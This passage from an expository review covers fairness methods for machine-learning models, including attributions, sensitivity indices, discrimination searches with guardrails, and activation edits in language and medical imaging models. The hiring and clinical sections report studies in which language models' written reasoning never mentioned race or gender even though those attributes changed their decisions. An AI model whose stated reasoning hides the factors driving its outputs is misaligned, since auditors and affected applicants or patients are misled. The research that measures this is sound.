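The refitted model replaces the attribute with the best prediction of it from the other inputs, and this prediction differs between the groups by $R^2$ on average. In the lender's training data, sex contributed 10 points directly and job status explained 17% of the variation in sex ($R^2 = 0.17$), so the refitted model still produced 1.7 of the 10 points through job status. If the other inputs predict sex perfectly, dropping it does not change the model's predictions.

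If the model uses the attribute in favour of the disadvantaged group, $c$ in the formula has the opposite sign and dropping the attribute widens the gap. This may be why Zhu, Bian and You found a wider racial gap on COMPAS after deleting race in the FairSHAP experiments, although their models were not linear.

Begley and colleagues observed the shift to proxies directly. They took a neural network trained on Adult and trained it further with a penalty on any change in the score when sex changed. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The old and new networks agreed on more than 98% of people and were equally accurate. The contributions of marital status and relationship had grown to replace that of sex, and the attributions still summed to the gap.

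### Repairs that aim at the gap

A developer can instead leave the original model unchanged and train a correction to add to its output. Begley and colleagues did this with a second neural network, using established training methods that penalise the outcome gap. Shapley values are additive, so the corrected model's attributions are the sum of the original model's and the correction's, and a developer can see how the correction works. On the Adult dataset, the corrected model used sex and relationship to offset the effect of marital status almost perfectly.

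The correction reduced accuracy only slightly. With one training method, the best corrected model with a parity gap of at most 0.10 had an accuracy of 84.7% on Adult and 74.2% on COMPAS. For a gap of at most 0.01, the figures were 83.0% and 73.2%. These figures are slightly optimistic because Begley and colleagues picked the best models by their test results. The explanation described how the correction had worked but did not guide it. That description would help someone decide whether using sex to offset another input is acceptable.

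Jain and colleagues used attributions to decide whose predictions to change. They started from an existing method that equalises error costs between groups by replacing the predictions of randomly selected people in the lower-cost group with that group's base rate. They considered the random selection unfair to individuals, so their method starts with the people whose race pushed them furthest towards a prediction above or below the base rate. If two people both have a score of 0.9, but race contributed 0.3 to one score and 0.1 to the other, the method would change the score with the 0.3 contribution first.

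On COMPAS, the group with lower error costs was Black defendants, and the method changed 224 of 1,555 predictions. The favourable outcome is not reoffending, so a false negative is an unfavourable prediction for someone who did not reoffend. The last row averages the two costs, which the method weights equally:

| | White defendants | Black defendants, before | Random selection | Selection by attribution |
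|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.8% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| False positive cost | 0.492 | 0.360 | 0.371 | 0.399 |
| False negative cost | 0.358 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.491 |
| Average cost | 0.425 | 0.410 | 0.420 | 0.445 |

Jain and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that selection by attribution matches random selection on group fairness. Random selection narrowed the difference in average cost from 0.015 to 0.005, while selection by attribution reversed the difference and widened it to 0.020. Selection by attribution also reduced accuracy more than random selection did, and it widened the gap in false negative costs, which already put Black defendants at a disadvantage. Jain and colleagues also conclude that their method improves fairness to individuals, but this is untested because they left defining a measure of individual fairness to future work.

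In a more recent comparison, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which does not use attributions, to their classifier on Adult. The gap in true positive rates fell from 24.1 to 2.4 points. Repairing the outcomes also changed the explanation of the gap, as the contributions of all four inputs shrank to almost zero. None of the remaining differences was statistically significant.

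The decomposition did not show which group was made worse off. The overall true positive rate fell from about 81% to 68%. Given the number of high earners in each group, the rate must have risen from about 60% to 66% for women and fallen from about 84% to 69% for men. The gap therefore narrowed mostly because the model identified fewer high-earning men, which an auditor who looked only at the differences between the groups would miss.

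## Measuring how much decisions vary and why

An outcome gap compares the averages of two groups. It doesn't measure how much one person's decision would change if their sex or race were different, or whether they would get the same decision if the model were trained again. Explanation calculations can also analyze this variation, by dividing it among inputs or by describing the applicants for whom it is largest.

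### Dividing variance among inputs

Engineers use sensitivity analysis to find out which inputs of a simulation have the most effect on its output. A popular measure is the Sobol index. For a model $f$ and an input $X_i$, it is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\big)}$$

If people are grouped by their value of the input, the numerator is the variance of the groups' average outputs. The index is the share of the output's variance that comes from this input alone. If the inputs are independent, the variance that no single input explains comes from interactions between them, and the shares for all inputs and interactions add up to 1.

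Of the men who apply to the invented lender, 80% have a stable job and 80% have a favoured postcode. If the two are independent, the job contributes 0.5² × 0.16 = 0.04 to the variance of the men's scores and the postcode contributes 0.1² × 0.16 = 0.0016. The Sobol indices are therefore 96% and 4%. The score is a plain sum, so there is no interaction. Approval at a cutoff of 0.75 does involve one, because only applicants with both advantages pass:

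| Source of variance in decisions | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Stable job alone | 44% | 20% |
| Favoured postcode alone | 44% | 32% |
| Interaction of the two | 11% | 48% |

Ghosh and colleagues' fairness influence functions turn such shares into contributions to the outcome gap. If a group's approval rate is $p$, the variance of its yes-or-no decisions is $p(1-p)$, so dividing the variance by $1-p$ gives back the approval rate. Let $V_{S,a}$ be the part of the variance in group $a$ that comes from the set of inputs $S$. The influence of that set is

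$$\mathrm{FIF}_S = \frac{V_{S,0}}{1-p_0} - \frac{V_{S,1}}{1-p_1}$$

and the influences of all the sets add up to the statistical parity gap. For the lender's gap of 52 points, the job contributes 26.0 points, the postcode 24.6 and their interaction 1.4. Shapley values for the same decisions gave 22 points to the job and 30 to the postcode. The two methods agree on the total but not on which input matters more, so a lender deciding which one to drop should recalculate the decisions without each.

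### The protected attribute as a source of variance

Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, apply the same indices to the protected attribute itself. For a yes-or-no decision, its Sobol index is zero exactly when the groups have equal approval rates, which is statistical parity. If one group makes up a share $q$ of applicants, the gap is $\Delta$ and the overall approval rate is $p$, the index is

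$$S_A = \frac{q(1-q)\,\Delta^2}{p(1-p)}$$

At the lender's cutoff of 0.5, sex accounts for 17% of the variance in decisions, which may seem low given the 40-point gap between men and women. If women were only 5% of applicants, the index would fall to 4% with the same gap. The index also has no sign, so it does not show which group is worse off. Developers should therefore report the gap as well.

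The index is more useful for separating direct effects from proxies. Standard sensitivity analysis assumes independent inputs, but protected attributes are usually correlated with other inputs. Bénesse and colleagues therefore use two versions of each index, one that includes the effects of correlation and one that removes them. Sex accounts for 23% of the variance in the lender's scores when those effects are included, and none when they are removed. The researchers call the difference a "bouncing" effect, because the attribute affects the output only through another input.

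*Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) points out that Sobol indices describe variation around the mean, so they are less suitable for studying the median or the extremes. Cramér-von-Mises indices instead measure how much an input affects whether the output falls below a threshold, across all possible thresholds. In the earlier example of men who all score 0.5 and women who score 0.2 or 0.8, the Sobol index of sex is zero, but with equal numbers of men and women the Cramér-von-Mises index is one third.

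On the Adult data, Bénesse and colleagues found that sex influenced a gradient-boosted model largely through other inputs. On COMPAS, they found that race had almost no influence on the risk scores but did influence the scores' errors, measured against actual reoffending. They describe the algorithm's predictions as fair on this basis. However, with correlation removed, the index was zero for every input, including age and previous offences, so a zero for race is weak evidence that the scores did not depend on it.

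### Searching for unequal treatment of one person

An average over the population can hide a few people for whom sex or race matters a great deal. *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) proposes a score that a developer can calculate for each prediction of a deployed classifier:

$$\mathrm{PS}(x) = |\nabla \mathcal{A}(x)| \cdot |\nabla \mathcal{F}(x)|$$

The first factor weights each input by its relation to protected status, and the second is the size of the classifier's slope with respect to that input. The score is high if a prediction is sensitive to inputs that carry information about the protected attribute. But a slope describes the effect of a very small change in an input, and changing a person's recorded race is not a small change.

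Other methods change people's protected attributes and look for those whose prediction changes. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) go beyond comparing pairs by scoring one set of unprotected inputs, such as job and education, with every combination of protected attributes. They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bands 0.05 wide and call the model $k$-discriminant for that profile if the scores fall in $k$ different bands. A count of 1 means that the protected attributes barely matter, and a count of 20 means that the same qualifications can produce almost any score.

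Their search works as follows:

1. Write two copies of the neural network as a set of linear equations with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron. Give both copies the same unprotected inputs but allow different protected ones.
2. Ask a solver for the largest possible difference between the two outputs. If it is at most 0.05, no discriminatory pair exists. Otherwise the solver returns an example.
3. Starting from that example, score all protected combinations and count the bands.
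4. Move to other profiles, usually keeping those with higher counts but sometimes accepting a lower one to avoid getting stuck. Call the solver again for fresh starting points.

Step 2 is meant to prove fairness, but the results give reason for caution. Akash and colleagues report that they certified two networks trained on bank marketing data as fair, yet an earlier verification tool, Fairify, found discriminatory pairs in both. Unless the tools tested different conditions, one of these results must be wrong.

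On 12 networks that predict high income from the Adult data, the highest counts averaged between 16.5 and 20 bands. Counts this high were rare. In one network, AC2, a typical four-hour search found 2,245 profiles with a count of at least 2, and only about four of them reached the maximum of 19. The search picks out problem profiles, so these numbers don't measure the share of real people affected. Where age is a protected attribute, some of the spread may arise because earnings rise with age.

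### Rules as guardrails

To explain the extreme cases, Akash and colleagues generate 5,000 similar profiles, label the 5% with the highest counts and fit a decision tree that separates them from the rest. Each path through the tree is a readable rule. One rule for AC2 describes unmarried people who work between 39 and 64 hours a week, with further conditions on type of employer, country of birth and capital gains. Profiles that met the AC2 rules had an average count of 11.7, compared with 2.5 for those that did not. This is good evidence that the rules identify where the network is most erratic.

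They then used the rules in two ways. As guardrails, the rules stop the network from scoring anyone who meets them. The team also retrained the networks with discriminatory examples added to the data. The table shows how many discriminatory profiles a new search found in four of the networks:

| Network | Original | Guardrails | Retraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 1,927 | 2,316 | 1,172 | 1,113 |
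| AC2 | 2,245 | 955 | 1,244 | 836 |
| AC8 | 2,072 | 857 | 3,089 | 3,135 |
| AC12 | 1,662 | 7 | 1,483 | 1,112 |

Guardrails reduced the number in 11 of the 12 Adult networks. Retraining increased it in four, and often raised the highest count too. In AC2, for example, the highest count rose from 19 to 20. Retraining gives the network new examples, but the network can still become erratic elsewhere. Guardrails are more predictable because they leave the network unchanged and withhold its answer on some applications, but someone must still decide those applications.

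### Fairness invariants

These searches hold the unprotected inputs fixed, so they miss discrimination through proxies. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes both the protected attribute and the inputs that depend on it. Its method, Remi, pairs each person with a counterfactual version, labels the pair unfair if the decisions differ, and trains a decision tree to predict the label. The tree's rules describe the inputs for which the program treats such pairs differently.

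Their clearest example is a small hiring program that never uses ethnicity. It hires anyone from a college ranked 5 or better, and otherwise requires years of experience minus college rank to exceed −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the rank of a person's college. An applicant with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16 gets the job, since 13 − 16 = −3. In the other group, the same applicant would have attended a college ranked 21 and been rejected, since 13 − 21 = −8. Of 30,000 applicants, 2,250 would have received a different decision if they had belonged to the other group. One rule, covering mid-ranked colleges and 12 to 15 years of experience, accounted for 301 of them.

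Guardrails based on the rules reduced the 2,250 cases to 2, but they also stopped 2,670 applicants whom the program had treated fairly. The employer would have to review about 4,900 applications by hand, more than half of them needlessly. The decision tree had separated fair from unfair pairs with a precision of 0.99, but that figure is evidently a poor guide to how many people a guardrail will stop.

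For neural networks, Akash and colleagues started from lists of cases that three existing search tools had found. The results for one Adult network were:

| Search tool | Cases before | After the tool's own retraining | After Remi's guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 7,173 | 7,571 | 4,111 |
| ExpGA | 26,647 | 15,687 | 4,234 |
| LIMI | 38,049 | 13,338 | 4,294 |

The guardrails did better than retraining every time, with reductions of 43%, 84% and 89%. But about the same number of cases remained whichever tool supplied the list, so the percentage depends mostly on how many cases the tool had found, and a count of remaining cases is easier to compare.

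Removing these cases does not necessarily narrow an outcome gap. If the people who review the withheld applications approve men and women at the same rates as the program did, the gap does not change.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Decisions also vary from one model to another because training is partly random and developers make many choices, such as the number of layers, that barely affect accuracy. If two models each predict a yes-or-no outcome incorrectly for 17% of people, they can disagree on up to 34% of people, because exactly one model is wrong wherever they disagree.

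Suppose the lender is choosing between a rule that approves everyone with a stable job and one that approves everyone with a favoured postcode. The rules are equally accurate if half of the applicants with only a stable job would repay, and so would half of those with only a favoured postcode. But the rules disagree about 32% of men and 46% of women. A woman with a stable job but no favoured postcode gets the loan under the first rule because of her job, and is refused under the second because of her address. Nothing about her or the rules' accuracy determines which decision she gets, so the decision is hard to justify to her.

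The lender can also use this freedom to choose the rule with the smaller gap without losing accuracy. The gap is 40 points for the job rule and 50 for the postcode rule. US discrimination law has a related idea, the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Explanations help the lender compare the rules by showing which inputs each one relies on, and an attribution penalty during training can steer the model toward one of them.

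Models with similar accuracy can discriminate to very different degrees. The 12 Adult networks that Akash and colleagues tested were all between 81.7% and 83.4% accurate. In AC5, which was 83.4% accurate, 98% of the profiles that the search generated were discriminatory, compared with 0.4% in AC7, which was 83.0% accurate. A developer who compared only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer AC7. The networks had different structures, which may have affected the search, but the search alone is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

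Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, searched for better models deliberately. They used a genetic algorithm to vary the training settings and the decision threshold, and picked a model that balanced predictive performance, statistical parity and a measure of explanation stability. The parity gap in the table is the largest between any two subgroups, such as Black women and white men. The AUC here is for ranking positive cases above negative ones. Each cell compares an ordinary network with the selected model:

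| Dataset | AUC | Statistical parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.900 → 0.906 | 0.305 → 0.127 | 0.772 → 0.526 |
| German Credit | 0.768 → 0.765 | 0.315 → 0.187 | 0.416 → 0.376 |
| Recidivism | 0.998 → 0.998 | 0.260 → 0.055 | 0.042 → 0.097 |

The parity gap fell by more than 40% on each dataset with almost no change in AUC. These figures are optimistic because the algorithm compared candidates on the test records. On the Recidivism dataset, the equalized-odds gap more than doubled, so whether the alternative is less discriminatory depends on the measure. An AUC of 0.998 for predicting reoffending also suggests leakage.

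### Are explanations equally stable for everyone?

An explanation is of little use to an applicant if a trivial change in their data would produce a different one. Popoola and Sheppard measure this by making $K$ slightly altered copies of a person, $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(K)}$, and comparing the attributions $\phi$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^{(k)})\rVert}$$

A stability of 1 means the explanation never changes. The attributions combine SHAP with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions around one person. Popoola and Sheppard average the stability within each combination of protected attributes, taking the true outcome into account, and pull the averages of small subgroups towards the overall average to reduce noise. Their final measure, MESD, averages the differences between subgroups, giving the most weight to pairs that include an unstable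 subgroup.

Stable explanations don't show that a model's reasoning is good. A model that always relied on the postcode could have perfectly stable explanations, and so could one that used sex in the same way for everyone. MESD values also depend on the explanation method, and were higher with SHAP alone than with LIME alone.

On the Recidivism dataset, the ordinary network's explanations had a stability of 0.73 for one of four subgroups defined by race and gender, and 0.85 to 0.88 for the others. In the model that the genetic algorithm selected, stability ranged from 0.89 to 0.92. But the less stable subgroup had few members. The ordinary network's MESD also averaged only 0.016 over five splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.029, so one unusual split could account for most of the difference.

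On Adult, the method with the smallest parity gap (0.064) had the highest MESD, so equal approval rates did not bring equally stable explanations. But that MESD was 0.0043, compared with 0.0012 for the ordinary network, and stability is measured from 0 to 1. Applicants would probably not notice differences this small, but would be more likely to notice the method's reduction in AUC from 0.900 to 0.669.

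## Experiments inside language and image models

The earlier sections attribute a model's output to inputs with a fixed meaning, such as income or a postcode. A language model that screens CVs receives words instead, and an applicant's gender can show in a name, a pronoun, a women's college or the choice of adjectives. If an employer hides the name because an attribution singled it out, the other cues can still reveal the applicant's gender.

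Predictions from medical scans are even harder to explain. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes work by Banerjee and colleagues in which neural networks predicted patients' self-reported race from medical images. The networks used every region of the image and could predict race even when images were too degraded for experts to recognise as medical. Pixel attribution maps are of little use because there is no single region to highlight and the viewer cannot see race in the pixels. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three experienced radiologists judged patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays, but a simple classifier fitted to a network's internal features did better.

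Researchers therefore study a network's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes between input and output.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and edits

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a protected attribute from a network's activations, without changing the network. It is the same test as predicting sex from the columns of a loan table. Researchers usually report the probe's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

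To train a probe, a researcher must choose the attribute in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need this. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands:

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i + \varepsilon(h)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(h)$ is the strength of that feature for the given input, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(h)$ is the part that the features do not capture. Training penalises the error and the total strength of the features, which leaves most features at zero for any one input. People then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

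Both tools suggest edits. A researcher can set a feature to zero, raise it to push the output towards a concept (known as steering), or remove the direction in $h$ that separates two groups. Together, probes and edits can test three claims that discussions of bias often merge:

1. The activations contain information about the protected attribute.
2. The model uses that information.
3. Removing it narrows the outcome gap.

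In the example of the invented lender's rule, job and postcode can stand in for the activations. A probe can guess an applicant's sex from them with 76% accuracy, although the rule never uses sex. If the lender erased sex by transforming the two inputs until men and women had the same averages, the gap in mean scores would fall from 0.25 to zero. But the edit would also erase the difference in job status, which may predict repayment. A smaller gap after an edit therefore does not prove that the model used sex itself.

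### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

The clearest success for this approach comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies, to train a classifier that separates professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The procedure was:

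1. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy. This left 67 features.
2. Read the texts that activate each feature, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

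The third column below gives the share of test cases in which the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relationship. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Version | Correct profession | Match with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
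| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This experiment supports all three claims. The original classifier mostly sorted people by gender, and removing the gender features both stopped this and raised accuracy for the worst-off group. Neurons, the network's individual units, did worse than features, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to help choose the neurons but not the features.

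Retraining did not make the model rely on gender again. By contrast, when Begley and colleagues penalised a network for using sex, it shifted to marital status and relationship. One likely reason for the difference is that the 55 features covered language associated with women as well as explicit gender words. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task with a different method of selecting features and got comparable results.

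The task was easy in two respects, though. The language model, Pythia-70M, has only 70 million parameters, and a person could read all 67 features. Gender also had no relationship to profession in the test data, so removing it could only help accuracy. Lenders and hospitals often have good reason to use inputs that are correlated with a protected attribute.

### Hiring decisions

Employers use far larger models to screen applicants, and they usually try to prevent bias by adding an instruction to the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions work. They gave models real CVs from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between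 versions of the same CVs.

The differences were close to zero when the prompt was simple and included an instruction against discrimination. They returned when the researchers added details of a real vacancy, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the difference rose from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of 6 to 9 points by race when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed these differences, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. The largest differences were about 12 points, and they always favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from the company description made little difference.

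The models' written reasoning did not reveal any of this, so an employer who audited the models by reading it would have found nothing wrong. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning by keyword and with another language model, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about the 63 CVs where its decision changed with the applicant's apparent group.

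Their alternative was to edit the activations:

1. At each layer, average the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The texts come from a separate, synthetic set of scenarios.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, divide each entry by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the race direction $u$.
3. Calculate the midpoint $m$ between the two groups' average positions along $u$.
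4. While the model is screening CVs, move every activation to that midpoint:

$$h' = h - (u^{\top}h - m)\,u$$

They did the same for gender. If the two groups averaged 3 and 1 along the race direction, every applicant would end up at 2, and the rest of the activation would not change. Setting the position to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, probably because zero was far from any value they normally produce.

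The edit reduced the differences to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only cue was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. This is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college and using it. Most models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only slightly after the edit. The drop was 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

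In earlier work cited by Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan used a similar edit to erase racial information from two smaller models. This cut bias by about half, but the edit generalised poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

Like the discriminative risk that FairSHAP reduces, this measure of bias can miss an outcome gap between real applicants. If women in the applicant pool have shorter work histories, a model can pass this test and still select fewer of them for interviews. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could apply it only to open models, not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

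### Which group benefits?

Later studies disagree about who gains from bias in hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each of 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applications and found that the direction of the bias reversed between generations of models. Models that favoured names associated with Black people also tended to favour women's names. Only one model favoured names associated with white people, and it also favoured men's names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that many earlier studies found higher scores for women, and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

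The type of decision may also matter. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which were already old when the study was done.

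Keita and colleagues had also given the male versions adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones adjectives such as "empathetic", so they ran a second experiment on 300 CVs to separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. They instructed each of four models to act as a regular recruiter and, separately, as a senior expert. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models acting as regular recruiters and in one acting as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this second effect, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap. Hiding the name, title and pronouns would therefore have left much of the gap.

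These disagreements are a reason to edit activations to a midpoint, which does not require the employer to know in advance which group benefits. A correction that adds points for one group could worsen discrimination after a model update. But the evidence for the edit comes from open models released in 2024 and 2025, and its effect on newer ones is uncertain.

### Race in clinical language models

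Results from medicine are less encouraging. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge summaries through two small models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and trained a probe to predict from the sparse autoencoder's features whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature in each model responded to phrases such as "African American" and alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

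The same feature also responded to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Word-level attributions would probably not have revealed this, because they do not show that a model represents "cocaine" and "African American" partly in the same way.

To test whether the feature affected decisions, Ahsan and Wallace amplified it while the models judged from 500 clinical notes whether patients might become belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models' reasoning never mentioned race as a factor. The researchers chose the strength of the steering partly by how many yes answers it produced, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect of race on decisions about ordinary patients, and the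 contrast with the feature for white patients is more informative.

Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. The researchers asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, and counted how many were Black:

| Condition | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
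| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Setting race-related features to zero barely worked on realistic tasks, in which the models assessed a patient's risk from a clinical note or decided whether to give pain medication. The researchers compared Black and white versions of the same case, and the log-odds of a yes differed significantly between them in all five combinations of task and model. Zeroing seven features in the smaller model, or nine in the larger one, had no effect on three of the differences and reduced the other two only slightly, by 0.05 out of 0.51 for uterine fibroids and by 0.03 out of 0.18 for gestational hypertension. Telling the model in the prompt not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of the five cases, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

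The features contained racial information, and steering them could change decisions, but removing them hardly narrowed the gap. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks racial information is spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, a developer could not remove the racial information without also removing useful medical information.

The method may also be part of the reason. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, along a direction calculated from the whole activation. Ahsan and Wallace edited only a few features that people had labelled as racial, mostly in one middle layer, so racial information could have remained in other features. Extending the removal to five layers did not help, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Both teams used Gemma-2 models, though of different sizes, so it would be useful to try the whole-activation edit on the clinical tasks.

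### Demographic information in chest X-rays

Image models offer more evidence on how the three claims relate, because researchers have trained and probed many of them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston for *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They used probes to measure how much each model's activations revealed about patients' age, race and sex. Their main fairness measure was underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model misses disease in people who have it.

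Differences in this rate were as large as 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that revealed more about an attribute also tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in recognising healthy patients and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Several training methods closed the gaps on held-out Boston patients with little loss of accuracy. One of these methods trains the network so that a second network cannot predict the attribute from the first network's activations. However, models with smaller error gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, as expected from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

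The improvements did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. A separate model trained in California had almost no gap between men and women there. On the Boston images, its underdiagnosis rate rose 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points.

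Choosing the model whose activations contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. A probe can therefore help a developer who has no data from the hospital that will use the model. But a correlation across models does not show that any one of them uses the information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, had already pointed out that it was unclear how to establish whether a model does. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* also relies on the correlation between encoding and unfairness.

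### Removing the information from X-ray models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested the three claims separately. They took activations from existing image models and trained linear classifiers on them to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. They then removed the part of the activations that an attribute linearly predicts, retrained the classifiers and measured how much worse these became. The averages over six models were:

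| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Loss of AUC in detecting findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict, yet removing it made almost no difference to the classifiers' performance. Heart failure was harder to predict, but removing it reduced performance most, because it often accompanies the findings that the classifiers were looking for. Across 24 attributes, how strongly an attribute was statistically associated with a finding explained about half of the variation in these losses. The result covers only linear use of the attributes, since a nonlinear probe could still predict sex and race after the removal, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91.

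Kim and colleagues also found that removing race barely changed the racial gap, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. They conclude that the gap does not come from direct use of race and more likely comes from differences between groups in how findings appear and how common they are.

This result is less surprising than it seems because of how the gap is measured. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among four racial groups, and AUC depends only on how patients rank within their own group. Removing race subtracts roughly the same amount from the activations of everyone in a group. If the classifier's weights stayed the same, every score in the group would shift equally and its AUC would not change, just as adding 0.25 to every woman's score would not change the order of the women. Retraining can change the ranking a little, but this measure could hardly have shown a large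 effect. A shift does affect error rates at a shared cutoff, because it moves some people across the cutoff.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured error rates of this kind. They used a method called LEACE, which transforms activations so that no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the data used to fit it. They erased sex, race and age together from the activations of two existing image models, then trained small nonlinear networks to detect disease. The table shows how much more often the networks called ill patients healthy in each group than in a reference group, in percentage points:

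| Comparison | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40, compared with 60 to 80 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| 40 to 60, compared with 60 to 80 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Black, compared with white | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

The age gaps narrowed on both models, while AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. The change in the racial gap is uncertain, since the confidence interval for BiomedCLIP included zero and the change on RAD-DINO was small. For patients aged 80 or over, the BiomedCLIP gap reversed, from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 against them. The gap between men and women was close to zero before and after, even though a probe could predict sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's original activations.

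Incomplete erasure may explain the weaker results on RAD-DINO, though two models are too few to confirm this. After the edit, a nonlinear probe could still predict age with an AUC of 0.69 on RAD-DINO, compared with 0.56 on BiomedCLIP. The diagnostic networks were also nonlinear, so they could have used the remaining age information.

Askari and Golnari based their intervals on only three training runs and fitted the erasure on all patients, including those in the test set. They describe the erasure as a tool for analysis, not a remedy ready for use. A hospital trying it would need to fit it on past patients and then measure underdiagnosis in new ones, preferably at each site, because the corrections in Yang and colleagues' experiments transferred poorly to new sites.

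## Proofs and tests with known bias

Explanations of real models are hard to check because nobody knows exactly why the model decided as it did. They are easier to check for small rules that anyone can work out by hand and for models in which researchers have deliberately planted a bias.

### Attributions and outcome gaps

In the first section, sex had an attribution of zero under the lender's rule, despite the gap in mean scores between women and men. Adding 0.25 to every woman's score closed the gap, but sex then had an attribution of +0.125 for each woman and −0.125 for each man.

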